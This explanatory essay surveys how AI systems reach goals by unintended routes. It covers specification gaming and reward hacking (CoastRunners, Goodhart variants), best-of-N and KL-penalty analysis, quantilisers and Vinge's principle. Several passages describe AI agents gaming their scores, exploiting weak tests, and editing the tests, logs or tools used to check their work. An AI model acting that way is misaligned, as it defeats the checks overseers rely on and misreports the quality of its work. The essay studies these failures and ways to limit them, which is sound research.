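# Bugs, unexplained behaviour and unexpected routes to goals in powerful AI systems

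## What counts as a bug, an unintended route and unexplained behaviour

Powerful AI systems sometimes reach a goal, or collect the score that stands in for it, in ways their designers never considered. Many of these ways depend on bugs, which are mistakes in code, data, a task or a reward. Some of the resulting behaviour has an obvious cause once somebody looks for it, while some has no known explanation, at least at first.

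The usual introductory example is a boat race described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company's researchers trained an AI system to play the video game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing. The trained system instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

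This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The *goal* was to win the race. The *proxy*, the measurable score that stands in for what the designers want, was the points total. The *evaluator*, whatever assigns the score, was the game's scoring program; in other cases it may be another AI model or a person. The *environment*, everything the system could observe and act on, was the course with its targets and rival boats. The system was an *agent* because it took a series of actions towards a goal. It learned by *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. Circling the lagoon was an *unintended route*. Researchers use the terms *reward hacking* and *specification gaming* for getting a high score by an unintended route without doing the intended task.

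*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the points the boat earned by circling as a case of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based". Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, this means giving every position *s* of the boat a number Φ(*s*), such as the distance covered along the course, and rewarding the agent with Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for moving from *s* to *s*′. Over a series of moves the intermediate terms cancel, so a boat that returns to where it started has earned zero in total. The CoastRunners targets broke this condition because they reappeared. If one circuit earns *c* points, *n* circuits earn *nc*, which with enough time exceeds whatever a normal run of the course can earn. Nothing in the training procedure referred to winning the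 race, so training did not push the boat to leave the lagoon.

### Three sources of surprise

An AI system may do something its designers did not expect because it exploits a defect in its task or environment, because a defect in training changed what it learned, or because it learned a mechanism that nobody can yet explain.

The boat exploited a defect in its task. CoastRunners worked as its makers intended, but using its score to measure racing was a mistake. In other cases the environment contains a programming error, as when a simulated robot hooks its legs together and slides along the ground because the simulator's physics are wrong. Krakovna and colleagues attribute both kinds of failure to a false assumption, often one the designer never thought about. Their example from outside the laboratory is a system for directing traffic whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure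 has no security holes. They blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which did what it was meant to do. They also acknowledge that surprising behaviour is not always a fault. Move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol, came from the same kind of ingenuity as these failures. They know of no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones, so somebody has to compare the behaviour with what the designers wanted.

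*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, for instance a robot that moves a mug across a room without breaking anything. The design specification is the proxy the designer writes down, such as penalties for slowness and for coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot does. A bad proxy makes the design specification differ from the ideal, but even when the proxy is sound, a defect in training can make the robot's behaviour differ from the design specification.

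In a training defect, the system learns the wrong thing because the code, the software library or the data was wrong during training, not because it exploited a loophole. Amazon's experimental tool for rating job applicants is a borderline case. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before, and the model learned to mark down résumés containing words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers on the project noticed after several months. Rudner and Toner count this as a bad proxy, since the tool used resemblance to past hires as a measure of merit. It is at least as natural to call it a data defect, because the model reproduced a disparity already in its training data rather than finding a loophole.

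A trained system may behave in a way that nobody can explain even when the task is sound and the code is correct. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, calls AI "grown more than designed". He compares the study of trained systems to neuroscience, because researchers can find small mechanisms inside them but have no description of the whole that they can fully understand. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them and become harder to interpret as the systems grow more capable. The essay is testimony and contains no measurements, but Pachocki is well placed to know. Later investigation may still trace unexplained behaviour to an ordinary bug.

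In practice the three overlap. For example, the automatic tests for a programming exercise might contain an error that lets an empty answer pass. An agent in training stumbles on the error and gets full marks. Reinforcement learning then makes the behaviour more likely, so the defect in the task becomes a defect in training. The agent may have learned a trick that works only on this exercise or a broader habit of looking for weak tests, and its scores so far are consistent with both. Repairing the tests stops the reward for empty answers, but the agent keeps what it has already learned until further training changes it. Someone who sees it behave oddly on a different task a month later has to work out the cause from that behaviour alone.

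### Why a bug in a learned system is different

*Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) cites the standard engineering definition of a fault as a static defect in the software, and explains why it fits learned systems badly. Programmers of conventional software usually decide the expected behaviour in advance, and the program's logic lies in its control flow, the order in which instructions run and branch. A wrong output can therefore be traced to a wrong instruction. In deep learning, the technique behind current AI, the logic lies in the weights, which are adjustable numbers on the connections between simple units loosely modelled on neurons. Training repeatedly nudges these numbers to improve the model's score. Every line of the training code can be correct and the model can still behave wrongly, because its behaviour depends on the weights. A large model has billions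 of them, and no single weight encodes a particular behaviour.

Faults can therefore enter through the program, the framework it relies on or the data. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) uses a catalogue of 92 fault types, which earlier researchers compiled from 1,059 forum posts and bug reports and from interviews with 20 developers. Many faults produce no immediate symptom. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) calls these silent bugs and distinguishes them from crash bugs, which stop or hang a program. According to *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (2024), earlier studies found that more than 60 per cent of bugs were silent. The true share is probably higher, because these counts omit silent bugs that nobody noticed.

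Testing can miss silent bugs because a test needs a standard of correctness. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* concludes that no universal standard can catch them all, because the right output depends on the operation, the input and the context. Suppose an image classifier gets 91 per cent of its test pictures right, but would have got 94 per cent right if not for a mistake in the code that prepares the images. The program runs to the end and 91 per cent looks respectable, so nobody knows the classifier could have done better. If someone finds the faulty line, correcting it doesn't change the existing classifier, so the developers have to train again.

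### Earlier arguments about machines that surprise their makers

The idea that a machine might do something its maker did not foresee is as old as programming. Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform, but had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought the belief that machines cannot surprise anyone rests on the fallacy that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its output for untried numbers from the outputs already seen.

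Turing described training learning machines by reward and punishment signals. He called learning a search for behaviour that will "satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)", and expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil. The boat in the lagoon fits this description, because its training was a search that stopped at whatever satisfied the criterion.

Wiener (1960), a mathematician at MIT, saw danger where Turing had seen mainly promise. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he pointed to checkers programs that adjusted their strategy from the record of past games and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but he worried that they might do so only long after it had finished. A bottle factory programmed for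 maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it", that is, a proxy.

Arthur Samuel of IBM published a refutation in the same journal that September. He knew the example well. The Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel* dates his work on machines that learn, with checkers as the test case, from 1949. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes an extract in which he insists that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from infrequent malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions the machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's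 rules.

Samuel has the stronger argument about where the behaviour came from. People supplied the boat's scoring rule, and the circling followed from that rule. But this doesn't help anyone predict the circling, because, as Turing had already explained, people don't immediately see all the consequences of what they put in. Samuel also treats malfunctions as rare exceptions. If silent bugs are as common in learned systems as the surveys suggest, that exception covers many cases.

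The idea that faults can combine to cause accidents came from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. His theory depends on two properties, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled when a change in one part rapidly affects the others. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* attributes the Three Mile Island accident to four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could have handled any of them alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, the operators followed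 their training, and over half the core melted. Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will have such accidents however hard people try to prevent them.

Dulac and colleagues find Perrow's view too pessimistic. Perrow considered only one remedy, adding backup parts, which does add complexity, but engineers can also simplify a design, loosen its couplings or remove a hazard altogether. A ship needs lifeboats even if nobody can list every way it might sink. They add that accidents can happen when every component works but the components interact badly. The boat race resembles this kind of accident more than it resembles anything at Three Mile Island.

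*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies the theory to AI, arguing that AI components make a larger system harder to understand and so raise the number of normal accidents. One important difference is that Perrow's accidents are rare because several things must go wrong together by chance. In reinforcement learning, if an odd combination of circumstances earns a high score, training makes the agent seek it out. For the boat, that combination was three reappearing targets, which it hit on every lap.

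In 2015, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, by Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz in Communications of the ACM, listed five classes of AI risk: bugs, cyberattacks, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", control shared between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. Bugs were programming errors, and the remedy was the careful testing that autopilots and spacecraft already receive, though Dietterich and Horvitz noted how hard it is to guarantee that a machine-learned system will behave properly. The Sorcerer's Apprentice, a fable Wiener had also used, stood for bad instructions, such as telling a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible and having it drive at 125 miles an hour. The distinction between these two classes blurs when a system searches hard for a high score, because it can exploit a programming error in the simulator as well as a careless instruction.

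The old arguments leave three questions that only evidence can settle. The first is how such behaviour arises: which defects a system exploits, which ones change what it learns, and what investigators find when they trace a strange behaviour to its cause. The second is whether the behaviour grows with optimisation power, meaning how strongly a process selects for a high score. Krakovna and colleagues expect that it can, since a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, but better systems might also understand their designers' intentions better. The third is how much of the behaviour anyone can predict. The checkers programmer could expect to lose to his own program but could not name the moves, and it matters a great deal whether the designers of far more capable systems can predict more than he could.

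## Theory of search: why more optimisation finds more unintended routes

An AI system's optimisation power can grow in two ways. The system can select harder among the options it already has, or it can gain options because it has more tools, skill or time. A coding agent that writes 1,000 versions of a program and submits the one that passes the most tests is selecting harder than an agent that writes ten. An agent that gains permission to edit the test files has a new option, even if it writes only one version. Either change can let the system find an unintended route to its goal.

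### Picking the top scorer of N

Suppose a system draws candidate strategies at random and an evaluator scores each one. For nearly all the strategies, the score equals the true worth. These scores follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0 with about two thirds of its values between −1 and 1. One strategy in 100,000 triggers a flaw in the evaluator and scores 6, though its true worth is −5. The system draws N strategies and carries out the one with the highest score.

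This evaluator is excellent by ordinary standards. The correlation between score and true worth is 0.9994 across randomly drawn strategies. An engineer who checked 1,000 of them by hand would have a 99 per cent chance of finding no errors.

Write *p* for 1/100,000. A single draw misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, so N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^N, and the chance of meeting it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. If the flaw turns up it almost always wins, because an honest strategy scores above 6 only about once in a billion draws. Let *m*(N) be the average of the highest of N draws from the bell curve. The mean true worth of the chosen strategy is then

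(1 − *p*)^N × *m*(N) + [1 − (1 − *p*)^N] × (−5).

For N = 10,000, the chance of meeting the flaw is 9.5 per cent and *m*(N) is 3.85, which gives 0.905 × 3.85 − 0.095 × 5 = 3.0.

| N | Bits of selection | Chance of meeting the flaw | *m*(N) | Mean score of the chosen strategy | Its mean true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.1% | 2.51 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 9.5% | 3.85 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
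| 100,000 | 16.6 | 63% | 4.39 | 5.4 | −1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 99.995% | 4.86 | 6.0 | −5.0 |

The score rises all the way down the table. True worth peaks at about 3.3, when N is near 3,000. Once N is a little above 60,000, the system does worse than if it had picked a strategy at random.

The second column measures the same search in bits. Each bit of selection halves the field, so choosing one candidate from N takes log₂ N bits. The flaw's rarity is log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits, and the search starts to find the flaw reliably when it applies that much selection. Rarity therefore protects less than it seems to, because a flaw ten times rarer requires only another 3.3 bits of selection, and even a one-in-a-billion flaw requires only 30 bits in total.

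Researchers often use a slightly different measure, the KL divergence, or how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the known upper bound on the divergence from picking the top scorer of *n* candidates, which is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For 100,000 candidates, the bound is 15.2 bits instead of 16.6.

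Reinforcement learning builds on strategies that have already scored well instead of drawing N independent ones, so it can reach strategies that the starting system would almost never have produced. For a trained system, N is best read as the number of random draws it would take to do equally well.

### More options without more selection

The risk can also rise when N stays at 1,000 and the system changes. If one in 100,000 of the system's strategies triggers the flaw, the chance of finding it is 1 per cent and the mean true worth is 3.2. If the system gets better at the kind of work that uncovers the flaw, so that one in 1,000 of its strategies triggers it, the chance rises to 63 per cent and the mean true worth falls to −2.0, even though the system still considers only 1,000 candidates.

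A new tool can have a more abrupt effect. Picking the best of a million candidates is safe when the system cannot carry out the flawed strategy, and yields a mean true worth of 4.9. If a new tool then lets one strategy in 100,000 exploit the flaw, the same search yields a mean of −5. A good record under heavy selection is therefore weak evidence about how the system will behave with new tools.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts unintended routes into four levels, which fit this account. At the first, a model exaggerates surface features that tend to earn high scores, such as length or flattery. At the second, it finds shortcuts to an acceptable answer without the intended reasoning. At the third, it exploits the blind spots of the model that judges it. At the fourth, it changes the tests, logs or tools people use to check its work, which it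 can only do if it has access to them. Wang and colleagues explain all four with their Proxy Compression Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, an evaluator compresses many qualities into one score, so very different behaviours can earn the same score, and optimisation favours whichever is easiest to produce. The framework organises the evidence but does not show how often any of these behaviours occur.

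Wahi proves one part of the argument. If one set of policies contains another, the evaluator's largest overestimate in the bigger set is at least as large as in the smaller one, because the bigger set includes every policy in the smaller one. (A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing actions.) But a search may never find the most overestimated policy. The bigger set can also include better honest strategies, so searching it doesn't always lower the true value of the result. If Vinge's principle is right that a less capable observer cannot predict a more capable agent's exact actions, designers also can't simply list the new options and check them.

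### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the popular version does not distinguish.

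*Regressional* failure needs only noise. If the score is true worth plus a random error, selecting for a high score also selects for a positive error. If the error varies as much as true worth does, the top scorer of 10,000 has an average score of about 5.4, of which half, 2.7, is true worth. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect measure can avoid this. It is still the mildest of the four failures, because true worth keeps rising with N, though more slowly than the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the noise can discount the score accordingly.

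*Extremal* failure happens when selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between score and worth no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so the relationship between measured wind and damage changes at the top of the scale. The flaw in the worked example is of this kind, because score equals worth for every honest strategy but diverges from it completely at 6. Checking ordinary cases would not reveal the flaw, because they don't include it.

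*Causal* failure comes from changing a measure without changing whatever made it informative. A teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the marks without teaching the pupils anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run longer, but a system that selects for length then gets long answers that are no more informative.

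*Adversarial* failure requires another agent with its own goals. In an old story that is probably untrue, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras to collect it. An AI model that knows what its evaluator looks for could act similarly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* states that its experiments are unlikely to capture this behaviour, because the models were too weak to attempt it, and that its results might not hold for models that could.

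Manheim and Garrabrant assume a decision-maker who cannot see true worth and accepts whatever scores above some threshold. Their categories often occur together, and they describe mechanisms without predicting how often each one occurs. It still matters in practice which mechanism is operating. Discounting the scores of the honest strategies would not fix the flaw.

### When a proxy can be hacked

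A designer might hope for a proxy that is imperfect but safe, meaning that raising it never lowers the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth one point. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it is safe as long as the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, because no choice of rooms can score higher than another on this proxy but be worth less.

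That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. The robot could toss a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and doing nothing on tails. On average, this policy scores half a point on the proxy and is truly worth half a point. Cleaning only the kitchen scores zero on the proxy but is truly worth a full point, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. A policy's value is the sum, over situations and actions, of the reward for each pair multiplied by how often the policy reaches it. Small changes in a policy's action probabilities can make some pairs slightly more frequent and others slightly less. Unless both rewards give the pairs the same relative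 weights, some such change raises the policy's value under one reward and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't prevent this, but with a finite list of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The definition is also very strict, because a single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely a search is to find it. By this standard the worked example is hackable at N = 1, and would still be hackable if the flaw affected one strategy in 10⁵⁰. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Their theorem means that a designer can't hope to prove a proxy safe for every policy, but it doesn't establish how much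 search a given proxy can withstand.

### Goals the proxy omits

A proxy that contains no mistakes can still fail because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where several attributes that people value compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of those attributes.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and overall utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 5 of each, a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the system maximises it by raising each of those to 7.1 and letting the other two fall to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while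 overall utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower that attribute a little and use the freed resources for something the proxy counts. They also give the exact condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do that much damage. Diminishing returns are a typical reason the condition holds.

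This result applies when a system optimises an unchanging proxy without limit, in a world where gains in one attribute eventually require losses in another. It does not establish how soon the losses begin. One remedy is for the system to hold the omitted attributes fixed, though its designers would first have to know what they are. Another is for people to keep revising the proxy so that it covers whatever they currently care about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revision keeps improving outcomes if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If the system may waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

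### Heavy-tailed errors and the penalty for straying

Developers of language models already have a standard way to limit optimisation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. To stop the language model from drifting too far, they subtract from the score a penalty equal to a constant β times the language model's KL divergence from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage.

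In the worked example, the penalty works if β is large enough. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each strategy's original probability by *e*^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. With β = 1, the policy chooses the flaw 0.2 per cent of the time and the mean true worth is about 1. It chooses the flaw 18 per cent of the time with β = 1/2, and 88 per cent with β = 1/3. The designer has to find a value that allows some improvement and avoids the collapse.

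For some proxies, no value of β prevents reward hacking. Whether one does depends on how quickly the proxy's errors become rarer as they get larger. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, cite a 2024 result by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso that training with the KL penalty can still produce reward hacking when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger errors become rarer only slowly.

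Suppose the reward model's error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*², which is a heavy tail. Errors above a million occur once in 10¹² outputs. Consider a policy that produces such outputs 0.1 per cent of the time and otherwise copies the reference model. Its mean score rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, but its KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. Whatever the value of β, a policy can get a higher score with a smaller penalty by going further out along the tail. Because 99.9 per cent of its outputs are unchanged, its true value hardly changes. If the errors followed the bell curve, raising the mean score by 1,000 would require a KL divergence of at least 1,000²/2 = 500,000 nats, so the penalty would restrain the policy.

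El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that long tails favour Goodhart's law.

These results describe the limit. In practice, a reward model with bounded scores cannot give unlimited reward, and a training run still has to find an output that turns up once in 10¹². The theorem shows that a small divergence from the reference model is not enough to establish that the scores are real, though it doesn't show that the penalty fails in any particular model. The designer also needs to know about the tail, where checked examples are scarcest.

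### Selection when a model answers

Developers use the method in the worked example, which is called *best-of-N sampling*. A trained model writes N answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This happens at *inference time*, when the model is in use and its weights no longer change. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 analyse best-of-N sampling, partly because its mathematics is simpler than that of training.

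Khalaf and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They list four ways true reward can respond to more selection: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. They also present a theorem that, for best-of-N and similar methods, the curve of true reward against selection has at most one turning point. If so, a developer can look for the peak and stop there.

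The theorem is stated for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, but the worked example shows that this is too broad. At ten billion candidates, about ten honest strategies score above 6, so the top scorer is honest again and its mean true worth is above 6. True worth has therefore risen, fallen and risen again. Cutting off the far ends of the bell curve and adding a constant would make the reward bounded and non-negative without changing this shape. The theorem's single turning point does follow with a further condition, such as that true worth rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it.

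Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the peak also needs a sample of answers with known true rewards, which they suggest getting from a more expensive judge. That is reasonable when errors are common, as in their experiments, where they made the reward model wrong about the top few per cent of answers. But if a flaw affects one strategy in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain no errors, and a larger N would wrongly appear to be always better.

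Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy. The first part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second part grows as √(N × ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's ordinary answers. They prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases. In the worked example the flaw's error is 11, so ε² is 121/100,000, or 0.00121. Leaving out constants, the second part is 0.35 at N = 100 and 3.5 at N = 10,000, so a small average error produces a term larger than the whole range of ordinary scores.

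Their alternative, *pessimism*, draws many answers, sets a cutoff and picks at random, weighting each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A very high score therefore makes an answer more likely to be picked but never guarantees it. With a cutoff of 2 in the worked example, the method chooses the flaw about 0.5 per cent of the time and the answers it picks have a mean true worth of 2.6, however many candidates the system draws. Huang and colleagues prove that the method achieves the best guarantee possible in their setting, up to a constant, and that drawing more candidates never pushes it below that guarantee. To set it up ideally, though, the designer needs to know the reward model's average error and how often the base model produces good answers.

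*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also pursues pessimism, and describes a common diagnosis, that the reward model is scoring answers unlike those it learned from. The benefit of a softer choice varies in practice. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a soft version of best-of-N on robot control. Under one kind of error in the predicted dynamics, the soft version raised safely completed tasks from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent and cut safety violations from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. No single setting was best on both measures for every kind of error, and the paper calls the remedy modest.

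### Limiting the search

A designer could try to avoid limits altogether by writing a better proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses how much information a proxy must contain to be safe for an agent that knows its environment perfectly and judges actions only by their outcomes. In the simplest version of the model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, the agent must reach a safe one at least 90 per cent of the time, and any given outcome is attainable in only one environment in a billion. By the paper's formula, the proxy then needs at least 5.5 billion bits. Describing one safe outcome takes few bits, but the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable and so has to list an enormous number of alternatives.

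That figure depends heavily on the assumption that knowing whether one outcome is safe gives no information about whether others are. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but they assume that similar outcomes are about equally attainable, which keeps the number large. Reward models are useful because they generalise from one case to another, so the number of bits shouldn't be taken literally.

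Their observation about repairs is more robust. A designer can usually patch any failure that has come to light, but cannot list all of them in advance. Suppose the designer in the worked example fixes the flaw and a similar one remains that affects one strategy in ten million. With a million candidates, the repair raises mean true worth from −5 to 3.9, which is a real success. If the search later grows to 100 million candidates, mean true worth falls to about −4. (It would be −5, but about one time in ten an honest strategy now scores above 6 and wins.)

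Marklund and colleagues also prove Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can supply, optimising some proxy by some limited amount does better than acting without any information. The theorem supports the obvious reply to the arguments above, that nobody has to optimise without limit, but it doesn't specify how much optimisation is right.

Skalse and colleagues mention the *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a way to limit optimisation. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. The reasoning matches a remark in *Embedded Agency* that typical outputs avoid extremal failure, while optimising too hard produces atypical ones.

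With *q* = 1 per cent in the worked example, the system picks at random from the top hundredth of strategies. The flawed strategies are 1 in 100,000 overall and all fall in that group, so they make up 1 in 1,000 of it, and the system picks a flawed strategy 0.1 per cent of the time. In general, a quantiliser makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so expected harm of any kind is at most 1/*q* times what it was under that distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the flaw is or how high it scores, so heavy tails do not weaken it.

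Limiting the risk in this way also lowers performance. The mean true worth at *q* = 1 per cent is 2.7, a little better than best-of-100 at the same risk. This is below the 3.3 that best-of-N reaches at its peak, and well below the 4.9 that a million candidates would yield if there were no flaw. At *q* = 0.1 per cent the quantiliser also reaches 3.3, with a 1 per cent chance of choosing the flaw. At *q* = 0.001 per cent it chooses the flaw almost every time. A quantiliser caps the chance of choosing any strategy that people would almost never think of, whether it is flawed or excellent. Marklund and colleagues see much of the promise of very capable AI in such excellent strategies, for example a cure for cancer that no human researcher knows how to find.

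The guarantee also depends on the trusted distribution. If one strategy in 100 already triggers the flaw, a quantiliser with *q* = 1 per cent may choose such a strategy every time. In Wahi's numerical example, a little optimisation is enough to exploit a common flaw. The system has five possible outputs, and the evaluator gives 0.9 to a worthless one that the system already produces half the time. A tightly restricted adjustment, representing a prompt edit, cuts the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04 while the evaluator's score reaches 0.87. For the same reason, a language model that has learned to exploit weak tests would be a poor trusted distribution.

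Finally, the 0.1 per cent applies to a single decision. An agent that makes 1,000 independent decisions has a 63 per cent chance of choosing the flaw at least once. The designer can apply the quantiliser to whole plans instead of single decisions, but then the trusted distribution has to cover them, and people have much less experience of which long plans are safe.

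## Theory of prediction: what can be known about a more capable agent

A short argument suggests that designers cannot predict a system's behaviour move by move once it is better than they are at the task, just as an author cannot give a character cleverer plans than the author can think of. The argument is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he once tried to write a similar story, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

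### Vinge's principle

Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better than the people who wrote it. If one of its programmers could have predicted each of its moves, that programmer could have beaten Kasparov by playing them. None of the programmers was that good at chess, so none could have predicted the moves. The general rule, according to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, is that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Arbital was a reference site for which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, wrote many entries. Anyone who approves the design of a more capable agent must therefore do so without knowing exactly how it will act.

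The principle applies to predictors with limited time and computing power, which includes everyone who has to decide whether to switch a system on. A reader of the entry objected that a person with a pencil and enough paper could predict every move Deep Blue made by working through its calculations by hand. That is correct, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person checking one position a second without sleep would need more than 1,100 years to predict a move that Deep Blue chose in that time.

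Partial prediction is still possible. Many chess positions have only one sensible move, so an amateur might predict nine out of ten of Deep Blue's moves. If the mistakes are independent, the amateur would predict every move of a 40-move game about 1.5 per cent of the time. The amateur would miss four moves on average, and those are likely to be the ones that win the game. Similarly, someone who can predict nearly every step of a coding agent's work may miss the one step where it edits the tests.

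### Uncertain moves, predictable results

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so he would guess the same next move for both in any given position. His belief changes only his prediction of who would win a game between them. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but even before getting into the car he can predict that they will arrive.

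*Vingean uncertainty* is the name for this combination of less confidence about the moves and more confidence about the result. A thought experiment shows how it differs from ordinary ignorance. An observer who knows little chess gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance. If a machine that picks one of the 20 at random replaces Deep Blue, the observer's forecast for the next move stays the same, but the observer now expects the machine to lose. A strange-looking move from the random machine is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue probably means that the observer has missed something in the position.

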